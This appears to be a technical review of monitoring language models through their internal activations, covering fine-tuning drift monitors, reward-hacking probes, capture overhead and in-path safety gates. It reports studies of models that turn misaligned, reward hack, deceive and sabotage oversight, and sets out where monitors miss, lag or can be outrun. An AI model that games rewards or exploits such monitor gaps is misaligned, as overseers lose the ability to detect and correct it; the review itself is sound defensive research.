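At 25 per cent, the most convincing output signal came from questions on the topic of the training data. The model gave harmful answers to 8 per cent of 240 new medical questions, compared with none after training on correct advice. The power-seeking reading was 20 per cent, barely above the 16 per cent difference between two models trained on the same data. The harmlessness reading had moved by 54 per cent of its full shift, and repeated runs differed by only 2 per cent, but Kaplan warns that its percentages are the noisiest.

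At 7.5 per cent, the readings for power-seeking, honesty, corrigibility (accepting correction) and confidence were all between −6 and 0 per cent. Only harmlessness moved noticeably, by 23 per cent. These results give little support to the idea that 1 per cent of harmful data generally leaves a clear internal trace, but they don't refute CANARY, which uses a different score and was most successful on a much smaller model.

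Kaplan also investigated how reasoning hides the change. At 75 per cent harmful data, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning cut the drop in well-behaved answers from 20.9 points to 4.7. In a separate run, replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots cut the drop only from 22.9 points to 14.9, so the content of the reasoning seems to matter, although the effect of the dots is uncertain. The model rarely planned misbehaviour and then concealed it, since misaligned reasoning came before a well-behaved answer in under 2 per cent of replies.

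One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. Kaplan's data don't show which is right. Either way, the internal reading reveals a risk that becomes visible in the outputs when someone turns reasoning off to save money.

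The internal readings also moved for harmless reasons. Fine-tuning on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading without making the model behave worse on the self-interest test. This shift was about twice as large as the further shift caused by harmful content. An operator who compared the new model only with the original would have mistaken most of the combined shift for a warning. To separate the two effects, the operator needs a second model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data.

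### At an earlier training step

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* measured both activations and behaviour as training progressed. The researchers defined seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence. They found each trait's direction in the original model by subtracting one set of average activations from another, as Messenger's scanner does. One set came from instructions that expressed the trait and the other from instructions that contradicted it, with each instruction followed by the same 30 questions.

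Every ten training steps, they calculated

shift along a trait = (average activation now − average activation at the start) · trait direction

where the dot stands for the same multiply-and-add step that a probe uses. This gives seven numbers for each saved version of the model, or checkpoint. The team trained a statistical model called a random forest to predict the share of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. It flagged a checkpoint if the predicted share exceeded 6 per cent.

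The researchers trained the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others. They ran each test three times on each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a total of 36 runs and 468 checkpoints. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints where misalignment exceeded 6 per cent and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 251. Features from a small SAE did much worse, missing 32 per cent of the bad checkpoints and wrongly flagging 20 per cent of the others. Training loss, which developers already watch, missed 47 per cent of the bad checkpoints.

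But accurate detection didn't mean early detection. In the 24 test runs that became misaligned, the timing was as follows.

| First alarm, compared with the first checkpoint above 6 per cent misalignment | Runs |
|---|---|
| Earlier | 4 |
| At the same checkpoint | 16 |
| Later | 4 |

Internal drift preceded the change in outputs by a median of zero training steps and a mean of 0.4. The team concludes that the monitor is mainly useful for deciding which checkpoints need a full behavioural test, since it takes little compute. Kaplan interprets the result the same way, noting that the drift becomes significant at about the point where the answers become measurably misaligned.

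This is unsurprising, because the team trained the random forest to predict the current share of misaligned answers, so an accurate prediction crosses 6 per cent when the true share does. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became misaligned, which suggests that the monitor had some useful early information. A monitor trained to predict misalignment 20 steps later might use it better, but the study didn't test one. The team also checked only every ten steps, so it couldn't measure leads shorter than that.

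As a control, to test whether the monitor reacts to any fine-tuning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and separately on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmless training moved the activations 72 per cent as far as the dangerous training, yet the model gave almost no misaligned answers. A threshold on distance alone could therefore have raised a false alarm. The monitor instead used the pattern across all seven traits. In this experiment, it wrongly flagged only 0.9 per cent of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2 per cent of the misaligned ones.

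The monitor's performance also depends on the kind of training it learned from. When the researchers updated all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, the activations moved most of their final distance within ten steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA. With its old threshold, the monitor missed about 22 per cent of misaligned checkpoints from this full-weight training. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it missed all misaligned checkpoints, but retraining it with data from that model reduced the misses to 16 per cent. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began.

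Parekh reports an alarm at the first checkpoint of a training run with 5 per cent harmful data, while a clean run stayed below the threshold. The alarm came early in training, but Parekh doesn't give a later step at which the answers became harmful, so the result isn't evidence that the alarm came first.

### At an earlier token

To be useful during an answer, an internal warning would have to come before the harmful text. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, looked for signs of reward hacking, which means exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. For example, a model might stuff an essay with keywords because the grader counts them.

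The researchers fine-tuned two versions each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3-7B, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the last four layers, then trained a linear classifier on those features to distinguish the two versions of each model. The classifier gives each token a probability of reward hacking. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and layers and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

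Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on model versions trained on data mixtures the monitor hadn't learned from, using GPT-4o's judgements of the responses as the reference. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged responses that are bad with the share of bad responses that are flagged.

| Share of reward-hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
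| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |

These scores show fairly good agreement with GPT-4o, but we can't work out from them how often the monitor would flag a harmless response.

When the models reasoned for 64 to 512 tokens before answering, the timing of the signal differed between them. In Llama it was highest near the start and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon it rose late with 5 or 10 per cent reward-hacking data, but was more even with larger shares. So a rule that checks only the first 64 tokens might work for Llama but miss much of the signal in Qwen.

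A high score at the start of an answer may reflect the model's training history rather than any cheating, begun or planned, in that answer. The classifier was trained with every token from the reward-hacking version as a positive example, including tokens in passages where nothing was wrong, so it may partly have learned to recognize which version of the model was running.

The study also didn't test whether the monitor could decide early. For the F1 scores in the table, the monitor averaged over the complete answer, so it could decide only after the last token. In responses with reasoning, it averaged over the reasoning, so it could have decided before the final answer began. But to measure how many tokens sooner the monitor could decide, the researchers would have had to stop it partway and compare it with a judge that read the same partial text.

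Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies the idea to three much larger open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts across three common tests of AI agents. Its definition of reward hacking is broad and includes recalling a solution from memory when the instructions say to work it out.

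Goodfire built a direction for reward hacking by subtracting average activations on simple synthetic code examples. On ordinary internet text, it responded strongly to a passage about computers designed to do well on speed tests and another about an AI that hid information to cheat. Goodfire says its probes work in real time and catch cases that monitors of the model's written reasoning miss. That would be valuable, but it doesn't show that the probes catch reward hacking earlier. The announcement's list of findings includes neither an error rate nor how many tokens earlier the probes detect it. Error rates matter especially here because, where 96 per cent of attempts involve reward hacking, a monitor that flagged every attempt would be right 96 per cent of the time.

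*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows that a signal can look excellent in hindsight and still give poor warnings. Mahato and Ren tested OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In simulation, OpenVLA completed 57 of 100 tasks normally but only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image. They recorded one activation at each step and trained a linear probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

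The best probe, at layer 16, separated the last 15 steps before a failure from other steps with an AUC of 0.972. An output-based measure, which tracked how much the model's chosen movements varied when the image changed slightly, had an AUC of 0.496, no better than chance. But with its alarm threshold set on runs with normal images, the probe raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run. Stopping the robot at every warning would interrupt it very often, although some warnings may have been justified, since 43 of the 100 normal runs failed.

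This can happen even with a high AUC because a run contains many steps. If a run has 300 harmless steps and the probe wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, it raises three false warnings. A probe that checks each of the 300 tokens in the support assistant's answers would have the same problem.

The AUC may overstate the probe's performance. Mahato and Ren trained and tested the probe on the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so it may partly have recognised familiar situations. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUC fell to 0.689. They claim only to separate failures in hindsight, not to predict them in new runs.

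### At an earlier date in service

None of these experiments followed the activations of a live service over weeks or months. Kaplan reviews several studies of deployed models, all of which observed the models from outside. One compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. Another tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A service can therefore change while keeping the same name, but these studies can't show whether its activations changed before its outputs did.

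Results from training steps are a poor guide to what would happen in deployment. During training, the weights change a little at every step, so one measurement can cross its limit before another. A deployed model's weights usually change all at once when the operator installs a new version. Activations and answers then start to differ at the same request, and the first alarm comes from whichever measurement needs fewer responses to show a clear difference.

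Counting how often features fire could reveal a change sooner than counting harmful answers. Suppose an update doubles the share of the support assistant's responses in which one feature fires, from 4 to 8 per cent, and doubles the share of harmful answers from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and an 80 per cent chance of detection, a test of that feature needs about 500 responses, or seven minutes of average traffic. Testing all 65,536 features with the Bonferroni correction needs about 1,200 responses. A test of harmful answers needs more than 20,000, or about five hours of traffic, even if a judge could recognise every harmful answer immediately. But these figures assume the update has a large effect on a common feature, and no published experiment shows how often that happens when answers get worse.

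To find out whether internal signals change first, an operator would need feature statistics and output scores from the same months, and the dates of every release and known fault. It could then count how many hours each alarm took to detect each fault, and how many times each went off when nothing was wrong. Anthropic's three serving bugs would make a good test for anyone with activation records from that period, because the company later worked out when each bug began.

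### Could a better output test warn just as early?

How far an internal signal appears to lead a model's outputs depends on which output test researchers compare it with. A model calculates its token probabilities from its activations, so an internal change that affects the answers must also affect those probabilities. Much of this effect is hard to see in sampled text. If training raises the probability of a harmful word from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the model will still rarely write it, but a test that measures the probabilities directly can detect the tenfold increase.

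Some evidence suggests that such a test can match an internal one. In a separate experiment on distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts, Parekh compared CANARY with a measure of how far the two models' token probabilities differed, and both had an AUC of 0.96. Parekh argues that CANARY is still more useful because its features help to locate and remove the problem. That is reasonable, but it concerns diagnosis, not timing. The paper's main claim also needs a comparison of how well the two methods detect models trained on 1 per cent harmful data, and the paper doesn't report that result for the probability measure.

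Even crude measurements of outputs can be sensitive to changes in a model. Before fine-tuning, Kaplan's reasoning model almost never used up its limit of 8,000 tokens without answering. It did so at least once on 30 per cent of the questions after fine-tuning on correct advice, and on 40 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Counting unfinished answers would have revealed the change without any access to the model's activations, but not whether the change was harmful.

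Whether a change shows up in outputs also depends on which questions the model is asked. Wang and colleagues trained one model to cheat on coding problems, and it scored zero on their main misalignment test although its toxic persona feature had risen. Other tests of its outputs did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight. The feature's advantage was that it responded to a kind of misbehaviour the researchers hadn't selected it to detect.

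Internal readings can also need less data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. The trait readings took 115 prompts and no generated text, and choosing different prompts changed the readings by 1 to 3 per cent. But repeating the training with a different random seed changed some readings by about 20 per cent. More prompts can't remove that uncertainty, so a developer who wants to know whether the training data caused a shift has to repeat the training.

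A fair comparison of internal and output tests would give both the same false-alarm rate on harmless changes. Every training step slightly shifts almost all activations and token probabilities, so either test could appear to detect a change first if its threshold were low enough. Researchers could, for example, make 20 harmless fine-tunes and set each test's threshold so that it flags one of them. They would then run both tests on the same harmful models, at the same doses and training steps, with the same computing budget. They would have to choose the internal features beforehand, using other models. The output test should include token probabilities, questions on the topic of the training data and, for models that reason, answers with reasoning on and off.

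They should also state how small a change each test could have missed. Kaplan does this for outputs. With reasoning off, the self-interest test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of 8 points at the 25 per cent dose, so the measured drop of 4.7 points doesn't show whether the answers had changed. Kaplan's study comes closest to a fair comparison because it applied both kinds of measurement to the same models and included a matched harmless fine-tune. But it didn't set both to the same false-alarm rate, and its output tests used generated answers rather than token probabilities.

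## How can activations be read without slowing the model?

The chip that runs a model overwrites most activations within milliseconds, so the operator has to copy any they want to keep while the model is running. The simplest way to do this can more than double the time each step takes. Better designs reduce the extra time to a few per cent by letting the model continue while another part of the machine collects the copies.

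### Why simple hooks are slow

The graphics processor (GPU) does the model's arithmetic, and the ordinary processor (CPU) gives it instructions. Normally the CPU queues instructions well ahead, so the GPU always has work waiting. PyTorch, which developers use to write many open-weight models, lets them attach hooks, pieces of Python code that run when the model reaches a chosen point. If a hook copies an activation to the CPU's memory straight away, the CPU has to wait for the GPU to finish the layer and for the copy to arrive. The CPU queues nothing new in the meantime, so the GPU then has to wait for it. With such a hook on each of the model's 80 layers, the support assistant's server would stop 80 times per decode step.

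Python hooks also don't work with CUDA graphs. A CUDA graph records a fixed series of GPU operations that the server can replay with a single instruction. This saves the most time during decode, when each step involves little arithmetic and issuing instructions takes up a larger share of the time. But replaying the graph doesn't run any Python, so the hooks never fire. To use hooks, the operator has to switch to eager execution, in which the CPU issues the operations one by one.

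Captured activations also take up GPU memory. Serving software fills most of the GPU's spare memory with intermediate results for conversations in progress. Storing activations there leaves less room for these results, so the server can handle fewer customers at once.

Messenger's set-up for reading activations in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, shows the first two problems. It turns on eager execution and attaches a Python hook to layer 16 of a 32-layer Llama model. The hook moves one vector to the CPU and saves it to a file before the model continues. This is fine for a 40-second scan before a release, but not for live traffic. vLLM also puts the tokens of all current requests into one table. The hook keeps only the last row and overwrites the same file each time, so with 30 customers in the batch, it would record only one.

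In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of several methods for reading activations, including their own system, DMI-Lib. They ran Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on a batch of 64 requests of 128 tokens each, then generated ten more tokens per request.

| Method | Extra time in prefill | Extra time in decode |
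|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |
| Built-in option of the Hugging Face library | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| DMI-Lib with Python-style hooks and no GPU buffer | 21.63% | 63.67% |
| Full DMI-Lib | 1.36% | 5.05% |

The Hugging Face option hardly slows the computation itself but makes the model wait for the copying, which takes longest in prefill because that phase produces the most data at once. With the version of DMI-Lib that has no GPU buffer, nearly all the extra time comes from slower computation, partly because it can't use CUDA graphs.

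### How DMI-Lib works

DMI-Lib separates the copying into steps so that the GPU rarely has to wait.

1. The hook copies the activation to another part of the GPU's own memory, and the model carries on. The hook is a GPU operation instead of a Python function, so it can be part of the CUDA graph. Adding one takes two lines of code.
2. A ring buffer holds the copy. This is a fixed block of GPU memory that the hooks fill from start to end and then reuse from the start. After each copy, the GPU writes a 64-byte note giving the copy's position and length and marking it as ready.
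3. A program on the CPU keeps checking for these notes. When enough copies are ready, it moves them to main memory in one batch while the GPU continues with the model. Further programs split the data by request and write it to a database.
4. A policy determines what happens when the hooks produce data faster than the link between GPU and CPU can carry it. Under the completeness policy, the model waits until there is room in the buffer. Under the best-effort policy, DMI-Lib skips the activations of some requests.

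The copies don't identify the customer they belong to. The CPU can determine before each step which hooks will fire and for which requests, so it stores these labels in the same order as the copies and matches them later. This matters for drift monitoring because a mislabeled activation could end up in the wrong slice of the baseline.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (2026) describes a similar pipeline for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. This pipeline also copies activations within the GPU first, then uses a separate program to move them to main memory. Goodfire wanted the activations to train an SAE on existing text, so it needed only prefill and didn't support CUDA graphs. It reports processing 14,000 tokens a second on eight GPUs. At that speed, ten eight-GPU machines can process 3 billion tokens in six hours. Goodfire estimates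 that a simpler approach would take nearly a week. The post doesn't give the speed without capture, so we can't calculate the overhead.

### What DMI-Lib costs

In offline tests, Yu and colleagues ran 500 requests from two collections of real chatbot conversations on one H100, a data-centre GPU. They used models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. With seven hooks in every layer, or 224 to 280 in total, DMI-Lib added 0.4 to 6.8 per cent overhead, averaging 3.6 per cent. PyTorch hooks added an average of 46.9 per cent, and NNsight, a research tool for inspecting models, added 62.3 per cent.

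To test online serving, the team sent requests to vLLM at random intervals and copied the activations of every layer. The average overhead was about 6 per cent at moderate load. Up to 16 requests a second, the delay per token rose by less than 10 per cent on all three models. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

These results are good evidence that continuous capture can be cheap, but three features of the tests may flatter them:

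- The online tests lasted only 30 seconds at each request rate, so a backlog that builds up slowly might not have appeared.
- The delays are medians, which don't show whether the slowest 1 per cent of requests became much slower.
- The database was in memory instead of on disk. In a separate test, writing to disk increased the total time by nearly 5 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for the in-memory database.

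The overhead might be smaller on a model as large as the support assistant's, though Yu and colleagues didn't test one that size. Doubling a model's width doubles the size of each activation vector but roughly quadruples the arithmetic in each layer, so copying the vectors takes a smaller share of the work.

DMI-Lib slows down sharply when it has to record too much data. In a test of prefill alone, a small set of hooks added 12.9 to 31.6 per cent overhead, while turning on all 325 hooks, including those that record attention weights, added 575 to 726 per cent. Attention weights take up a lot of space because each attention head (a separate attention calculation within a layer) produces one for every pair of tokens. With 64 heads and a 1,000-token prompt, they take up 128 megabytes per layer, compared with 16 megabytes for the support assistant's residual stream.

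In another overload test, skipping some requests under the best-effort policy cut the overhead from 692 to 55.8 per cent, which is still too slow for most services. Turning off unneeded hooks beforehand is better, because it removes them from the CUDA graph so that they do no copying.

### Hooks that change the model's answers

A hook can also change the numbers it is meant to observe. To save time, the GPU often merges several operations into one and keeps the intermediate results at 32-bit precision. A hook placed between these operations forces the GPU to write the result to memory, often in a 16-bit format, which rounds it.

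Yu and colleagues tested hooks at each position in Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM. Hooks on the residual stream, the feed-forward steps and the final outputs left the model's output identical to the last bit. Only hooks on the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to decide which earlier tokens to use, changed the output. The change was slight and occurred in 16-bit precision but not in 32-bit.

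An SAE on the residual stream therefore seems safe in this respect, though the operator should check this on its own model by comparing outputs with the hook on and off. If the hook does change the output, it needs to be on both when the operator builds the baseline and during monitoring. Otherwise, turning it on could look like drift.

Attention weights are harder to read because fast attention methods never store the full table of them. To copy them with DMI-Lib, the operator has to switch to a slower method.

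### vLLM Hook and glassbox

vLLM Hook is an open-source plug-in from researchers at IBM. A configuration file specifies which layers or attention heads to read, and the plug-in can also change activations to steer the model. Yu and colleagues found an earlier version far too slow for live use. Even at one request a second, the median time to first token was 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 without the plug-in, and the delay per token was five to eight times as long.

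That result no longer describes the current version. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that capture now runs inside CUDA graphs by default, using preallocated buffers for each layer. They call the remaining overhead during decoding "small" but give no measurements, and they advise using as few hooks as possible. Reading queries and keys is one of the plug-in's main uses, and they say that reading does not change the model's answers. Yu and colleagues used a different tool, but their results for queries and keys are a good reason to check that claim.

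Glassbox, introduced on the vLLM project's blog, reduces attention to a few numbers before anything leaves the GPU. One of these shows how far an attention head concentrates on a single pattern. Calculating it directly would require the full table of scores *S* = *QK*ᵀ, where *Q* and *K* hold the queries and keys. Glassbox instead multiplies *S* by a few test vectors *v* without ever building the table:

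*S v* = *Q* (*K*ᵀ *v*)

For 4,000 tokens and vectors of 128 numbers, this takes about 1 million multiplications per test vector, compared with about 2 billion to build the table.

Glassbox also saves time by reading only chosen heads, and in the blog's example it reads them only every 32 or 64 decode steps. At one reading every 32 steps, a 300-token answer from the support assistant gives nine readings. A change that lasts a few tokens could easily fall between readings, and an answer of fewer than 32 tokens might give none.

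The glassbox developers list overhead measurements as future work, and their example command for production use turns on eager execution, which disables CUDA graphs. Losing CUDA graphs may slow the model more than glassbox's own calculations do. Of these three tools, DMI-Lib has the best evidence of low overhead, but vLLM Hook may be easier to adopt for an operator who already uses vLLM and needs only a few layers.

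### How much data has to move?

The support assistant generates an average of about 350 tokens a second, but busy hours and long prompts can push its servers much higher. Goodfire's 14,000 tokens a second suggests that 10,000 is a reasonable figure to plan for. At that rate, one layer produces

10,000 tokens × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes = about 164 MB per second

and all 80 layers produce about 13 GB per second. The link between an H100 and the rest of its computer can carry at most about 64 GB per second in each direction. All 80 layers would therefore fit in theory, but the CPU also has to sort the data and write it somewhere. If it could process only 10 GB per second, a ring buffer of 2 GB would fill in less than a second. Doubling the buffer would only double that time.

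Goodfire's figures provide a check on this arithmetic. Its activations for 3 billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token for a single layer, so each machine produced about 154 MB per second. Large models split each layer's work among several GPUs. Goodfire reads the residual stream just after the GPUs combine their results. Each GPU then holds the complete vector, so copying it from all eight would produce eight identical copies.

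The operator can cut the amount of data by reading fewer layers or responses, or by computing the features on the GPU. The table assumes 300-token answers and an average of 100 active features per token, with 4 bytes for each feature's number and value.

| What leaves the GPU | Data per second |
|---|---|
| All 80 layers, every token | 13 GB |
| Three layers, every token | 492 MB |
| One layer, every token | 164 MB |
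| One layer, 5 per cent of responses | 8 MB |
| Active SAE features at one layer, every token | 4 MB |
| One layer, last token of each prompt | 0.5 MB |
| Feature statistics for 20 slices, once a minute | 0.3 MB |

Computing SAE features on the GPU saves a lot of copying but adds arithmetic. For each token, the SAE multiplies 8,192 numbers by the weights of 65,536 features, which takes about 540 million multiplications. A model with the support assistant's dimensions would have around 70 billion weights and use each about once per token, so the SAE would add roughly 0.8 per cent to the arithmetic. This estimate comes from counting operations, and the real delay could be larger if the SAE runs inefficiently. The SAE would also use about 1 GB of GPU memory.

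The baseline counts the responses in which a feature fires, not the tokens, so the GPU must also keep each feature's largest value until the response ends. At two bytes per value, this takes 131 kilobytes per response in progress.

Feature statistics alone don't show which conversations caused a change. An engineer who sees the count for feature 20,417 double will want examples to read. The operator could count features in every response and also keep the active features, with their request IDs, for a small random sample of responses.

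### How sampling and dropped data affect a baseline

Random sampling makes the monitor less sensitive but doesn't bias it. If the monitor samples 5 per cent of the support assistant's responses, it tests 5,000 a day instead of 100,000. A feature that normally fires in 0.2 per cent of responses would fire in about 10 of the 5,000. With the same cut-off for 65,536 features as before, an alarm would require 31 firings, or a rate of 0.62 per cent, compared with 0.28 per cent when every response is counted.

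Dropping data when the system is busy is more harmful, because responses in busy periods differ from those in quiet ones. Suppose the refund feature fires in 4 per cent of 60,000 daytime responses and 8 per cent of 40,000 evening responses. The true rate for the day is 5.6 per cent. If the monitor drops half the evening responses, it records 4,000 firings in 80,000 responses, or 5.0 per cent. When a faster link later stops the losses, the recorded rate rises to 5.6 per cent, nearly nine standard deviations above the baseline, although neither the customers nor the model has changed.

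The operator can correct for this by recording how many responses the monitor dropped in each hour and slice, then giving the remaining responses more weight. In this example, the operator would count each remaining evening response twice. The correction works only if the dropped responses were a random sample of that evening's traffic.

Drop-recent, one of DMI-Lib's two built-in rules for dropping data, skips the newest requests in the batch and keeps those most likely to finish soon. This gives more complete records, but long answers spend more of their time among the oldest requests, so they will probably be over-represented. DMI-Lib chooses again before each step, so a response can lose its first tokens and have the rest recorded. If a feature fires on a single token in 4 per cent of responses, and the monitor misses a quarter of all tokens at random, the recorded share of responses in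 which it fires falls to 3 per cent.

DMI-Lib's other rule, keep-by-pattern, gives priority to requests that match a condition the operator sets, such as an opening phrase or a list of request IDs. Selecting requests by topic would bias the baseline towards that topic, but a random 5 per cent of request IDs, chosen in advance, would give a fair sample, provided the system can record all of those responses in full. The operator should then calculate its statistics from only those responses and ignore any others the system had room to record.

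### What "no latency cost" means

An out-of-band monitor adds no latency in the sense that answers never wait for its verdict, but it can still slow them by competing for the GPU. If capturing activations adds 6 per cent to the support assistant's 25 milliseconds per token, a 300-token answer takes about 0.45 seconds longer. Few customers would notice, but every answer would be affected.

The monitor can also reduce how many requests each server can handle at once. In Yu and colleagues' test of a 14-billion-parameter model using compiled code, reserving 2 GB for the ring buffer reduced the largest possible batch from 124 requests to 116. An operator whose servers were already full would need about 7 per cent more servers.

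The classifier itself usually adds very little computation. A linear probe on one layer needs only 8,192 multiplications per token, so nearly all the overhead comes from reading the activations. Goodfire claims that using a second language model to look for reward hacking is "slow and prohibitively expensive", but its summary of the findings doesn't report the price or delay of either that method or its own probes.

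The operator can avoid any overhead on the live servers by rerunning the conversations on a separate copy of the model. The glassbox developers are considering a similar arrangement. But the copy needs its own GPUs, and the amount of computation grows with the amount of text. Goodfire mentions that Anthropic's investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. If each were 2,000 tokens long, reprocessing them all at Goodfire's speed for Kimi K2 would take one eight-GPU machine more than two years.

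A separate copy also can't detect faults in the live servers, because it computes its own activations from the finished text. An operator that relies mainly on replay should therefore capture a small random sample of activations directly from every type of live server and compare it with the replay.

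## How much delay does a check in the path add?

Capturing activations slows a model by only a few per cent if the operator does it well. An in-path gate adds a further delay because it holds the answer until the check finishes. That delay depends on where the gate is, how fast the check runs and whether the model can keep working during the check.

### Where a gate can sit

| Position of the gate | What it can judge | What has already reached the user or the world |
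|---|---|---|
| After the prompt is read | The request | Nothing |
| At every token | The request and the answer so far | All earlier tokens |
| At every sentence | The request and the answer so far | All earlier sentences |
| After the full answer | The whole answer | Nothing if the system held the answer back, everything if it didn't |
| Before a tool call | The proposed action | Earlier text and earlier tool calls, but not this action |

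A gate on the prompt can stop a harmful request before the model writes anything, but it can't catch a bad answer to a harmless question. A probe can score the prompt's activations without a second pass through the text.

A gate that checks every token can withhold the token that sets off the alarm, but it can't take back tokens it has already released. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked for euphemistic ways to ridicule someone's weight. The risk score first passed the limit at token 105, so the system withheld that token and stopped, but it had already released 104 tokens containing four taunts.

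Checking sentence by sentence gives the guard more context for each decision but releases text in larger pieces. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a gate on BeaverTails, a public set of safe and unsafe answers. The gate flagged 76 per cent of the unsafe answers at the first sentence and 93 per cent by the sixth. For the 17 per cent it flagged between the second sentence and the sixth, the user would already have seen one to five sentences.

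A gate on the full answer avoids this problem, but the user then sees nothing until the last token is ready.

When an assistant can act, its actions may matter more than its text. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes two gates that Uber runs around its customer-facing agents, one on the user's request and one on the agent's final response. Neither checks the tool calls in between. With only these two gates, the support assistant could issue a wrong refund, and the output gate could then block only the sentence announcing it. Pal and colleagues plan to add checks on tool calls.

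A check that can block a refund must finish before the refund is issued, but it can run alongside harmless steps, such as looking up the order. If the check takes 200 milliseconds, a customer with one refund will barely notice, but an agent that makes 20 tool calls in a row will take 4 seconds longer if every call is checked. The operator can reduce the delay by checking only calls that change something, and skipping the check for searches.

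### Hiding the check behind the next sentence

SentGuard hides most of its delay with a small buffer, which collects the model's tokens until they form a sentence or similar chunk. The guard reads the request and the answer so far while the model writes the next chunk, and the user sees a chunk only after the guard has cleared it. Here is the same process for the support assistant, with chunks of 10 tokens and a guard that takes 36 milliseconds.

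| Time | Model | Guard | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.400 s | Produces the first token | Waits | Sees nothing |
| 0.625 s | Finishes chunk 1, starts chunk 2 | Starts checking chunk 1 | Sees nothing |
| 0.661 s | Continues with chunk 2 | Clears chunk 1 | Sees chunk 1 |
| 0.875 s | Finishes chunk 2, starts chunk 3 | Starts checking chunk 2 | Reads chunk 1 |
| 0.911 s | Continues with chunk 3 | Clears chunk 2 | Sees chunk 2 |
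| 7.911 s | Has finished | Clears chunk 30 | Sees the end of the answer |

The guard delays the end of the answer by only 36 milliseconds, because every check except the last runs while the model is still working. If the model paused for each of the 30 checks, the delay would be 1.08 seconds.

Yu and colleagues estimated these delays for an average response of 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks of 10. Each check takes 36 milliseconds on average, so 16 blocking checks add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. Overlapped checks add only 36 milliseconds at generation speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second. Even at 160 tokens a second, the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to generate a chunk, so the guard finishes each check before the next chunk is ready.

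At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes only 31.25 milliseconds and the guard falls behind by 4.75 milliseconds each time. For *n* equal chunks, a check time *g* and a chunk time *c*,

added delay = *g* + (*n* − 1) × max(0, *g* − *c*)

This gives 36 + 15 × 4.75 = 107 milliseconds, close to the 102.5 Yu and colleagues report. That is still far less than 576 milliseconds, but the delay now grows with the length of the answer. An answer of 2,000 tokens would finish about a second late. A faster model can therefore need a faster guard or longer chunks.

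The check delays the end of the answer by 36 milliseconds, but it delays the first words by longer. In the support assistant's timeline, they appear at 0.661 seconds instead of 0.400 because the customer has to wait for a whole chunk. With a slow model that generates 20 tokens a second, that delay would be nearly half a second. After that, the customer has text to read while the next chunk is on its way.

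The estimates also come from replaying saved responses in a simulation, not from a live server. They use the guard's mean time, but a real guard is sometimes much slower.

When the guard stops an unsafe answer, it saves computing time. On WildGuardTest, a benchmark with long unsafe answers, SentGuard reached its decision after less than 5 per cent of an answer's tokens on average, and stopping there saved about 450 tokens per answer.

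### Gates that read activations

SentGuard reads text, so a company can use it with a closed model, but it is a separate language model with 4 billion parameters and needs extra computing power to run. ADTGuard and PGuard instead read the activations of the model writing the answer. They can be much smaller because that model has already done most of the computation needed to interpret the text.

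ADTGuard adds a network of about 16 million parameters to a model whose own weights stay fixed. For each token, it picks four of the model's layers, combines their activations and updates a running risk score for the answer so far. The system releases the token only if the score is below a limit.

*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, describes a guard that reads activations from three layers and runs inside SGLang, a widely used serving program. Two of the guard's three versions keep a running summary of the conversation. They update the summary at every token but can calculate a risk score less often, for example once every 10 tokens, to reduce computation.

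| | SentGuard | ADTGuard | PGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Text | Activations | Activations |
| Model that writes the answer | None (replayed responses) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
| Hardware | Simulation | One A800 GPU | Four L20Z GPUs |
| Requests at once | One | One | Eight |
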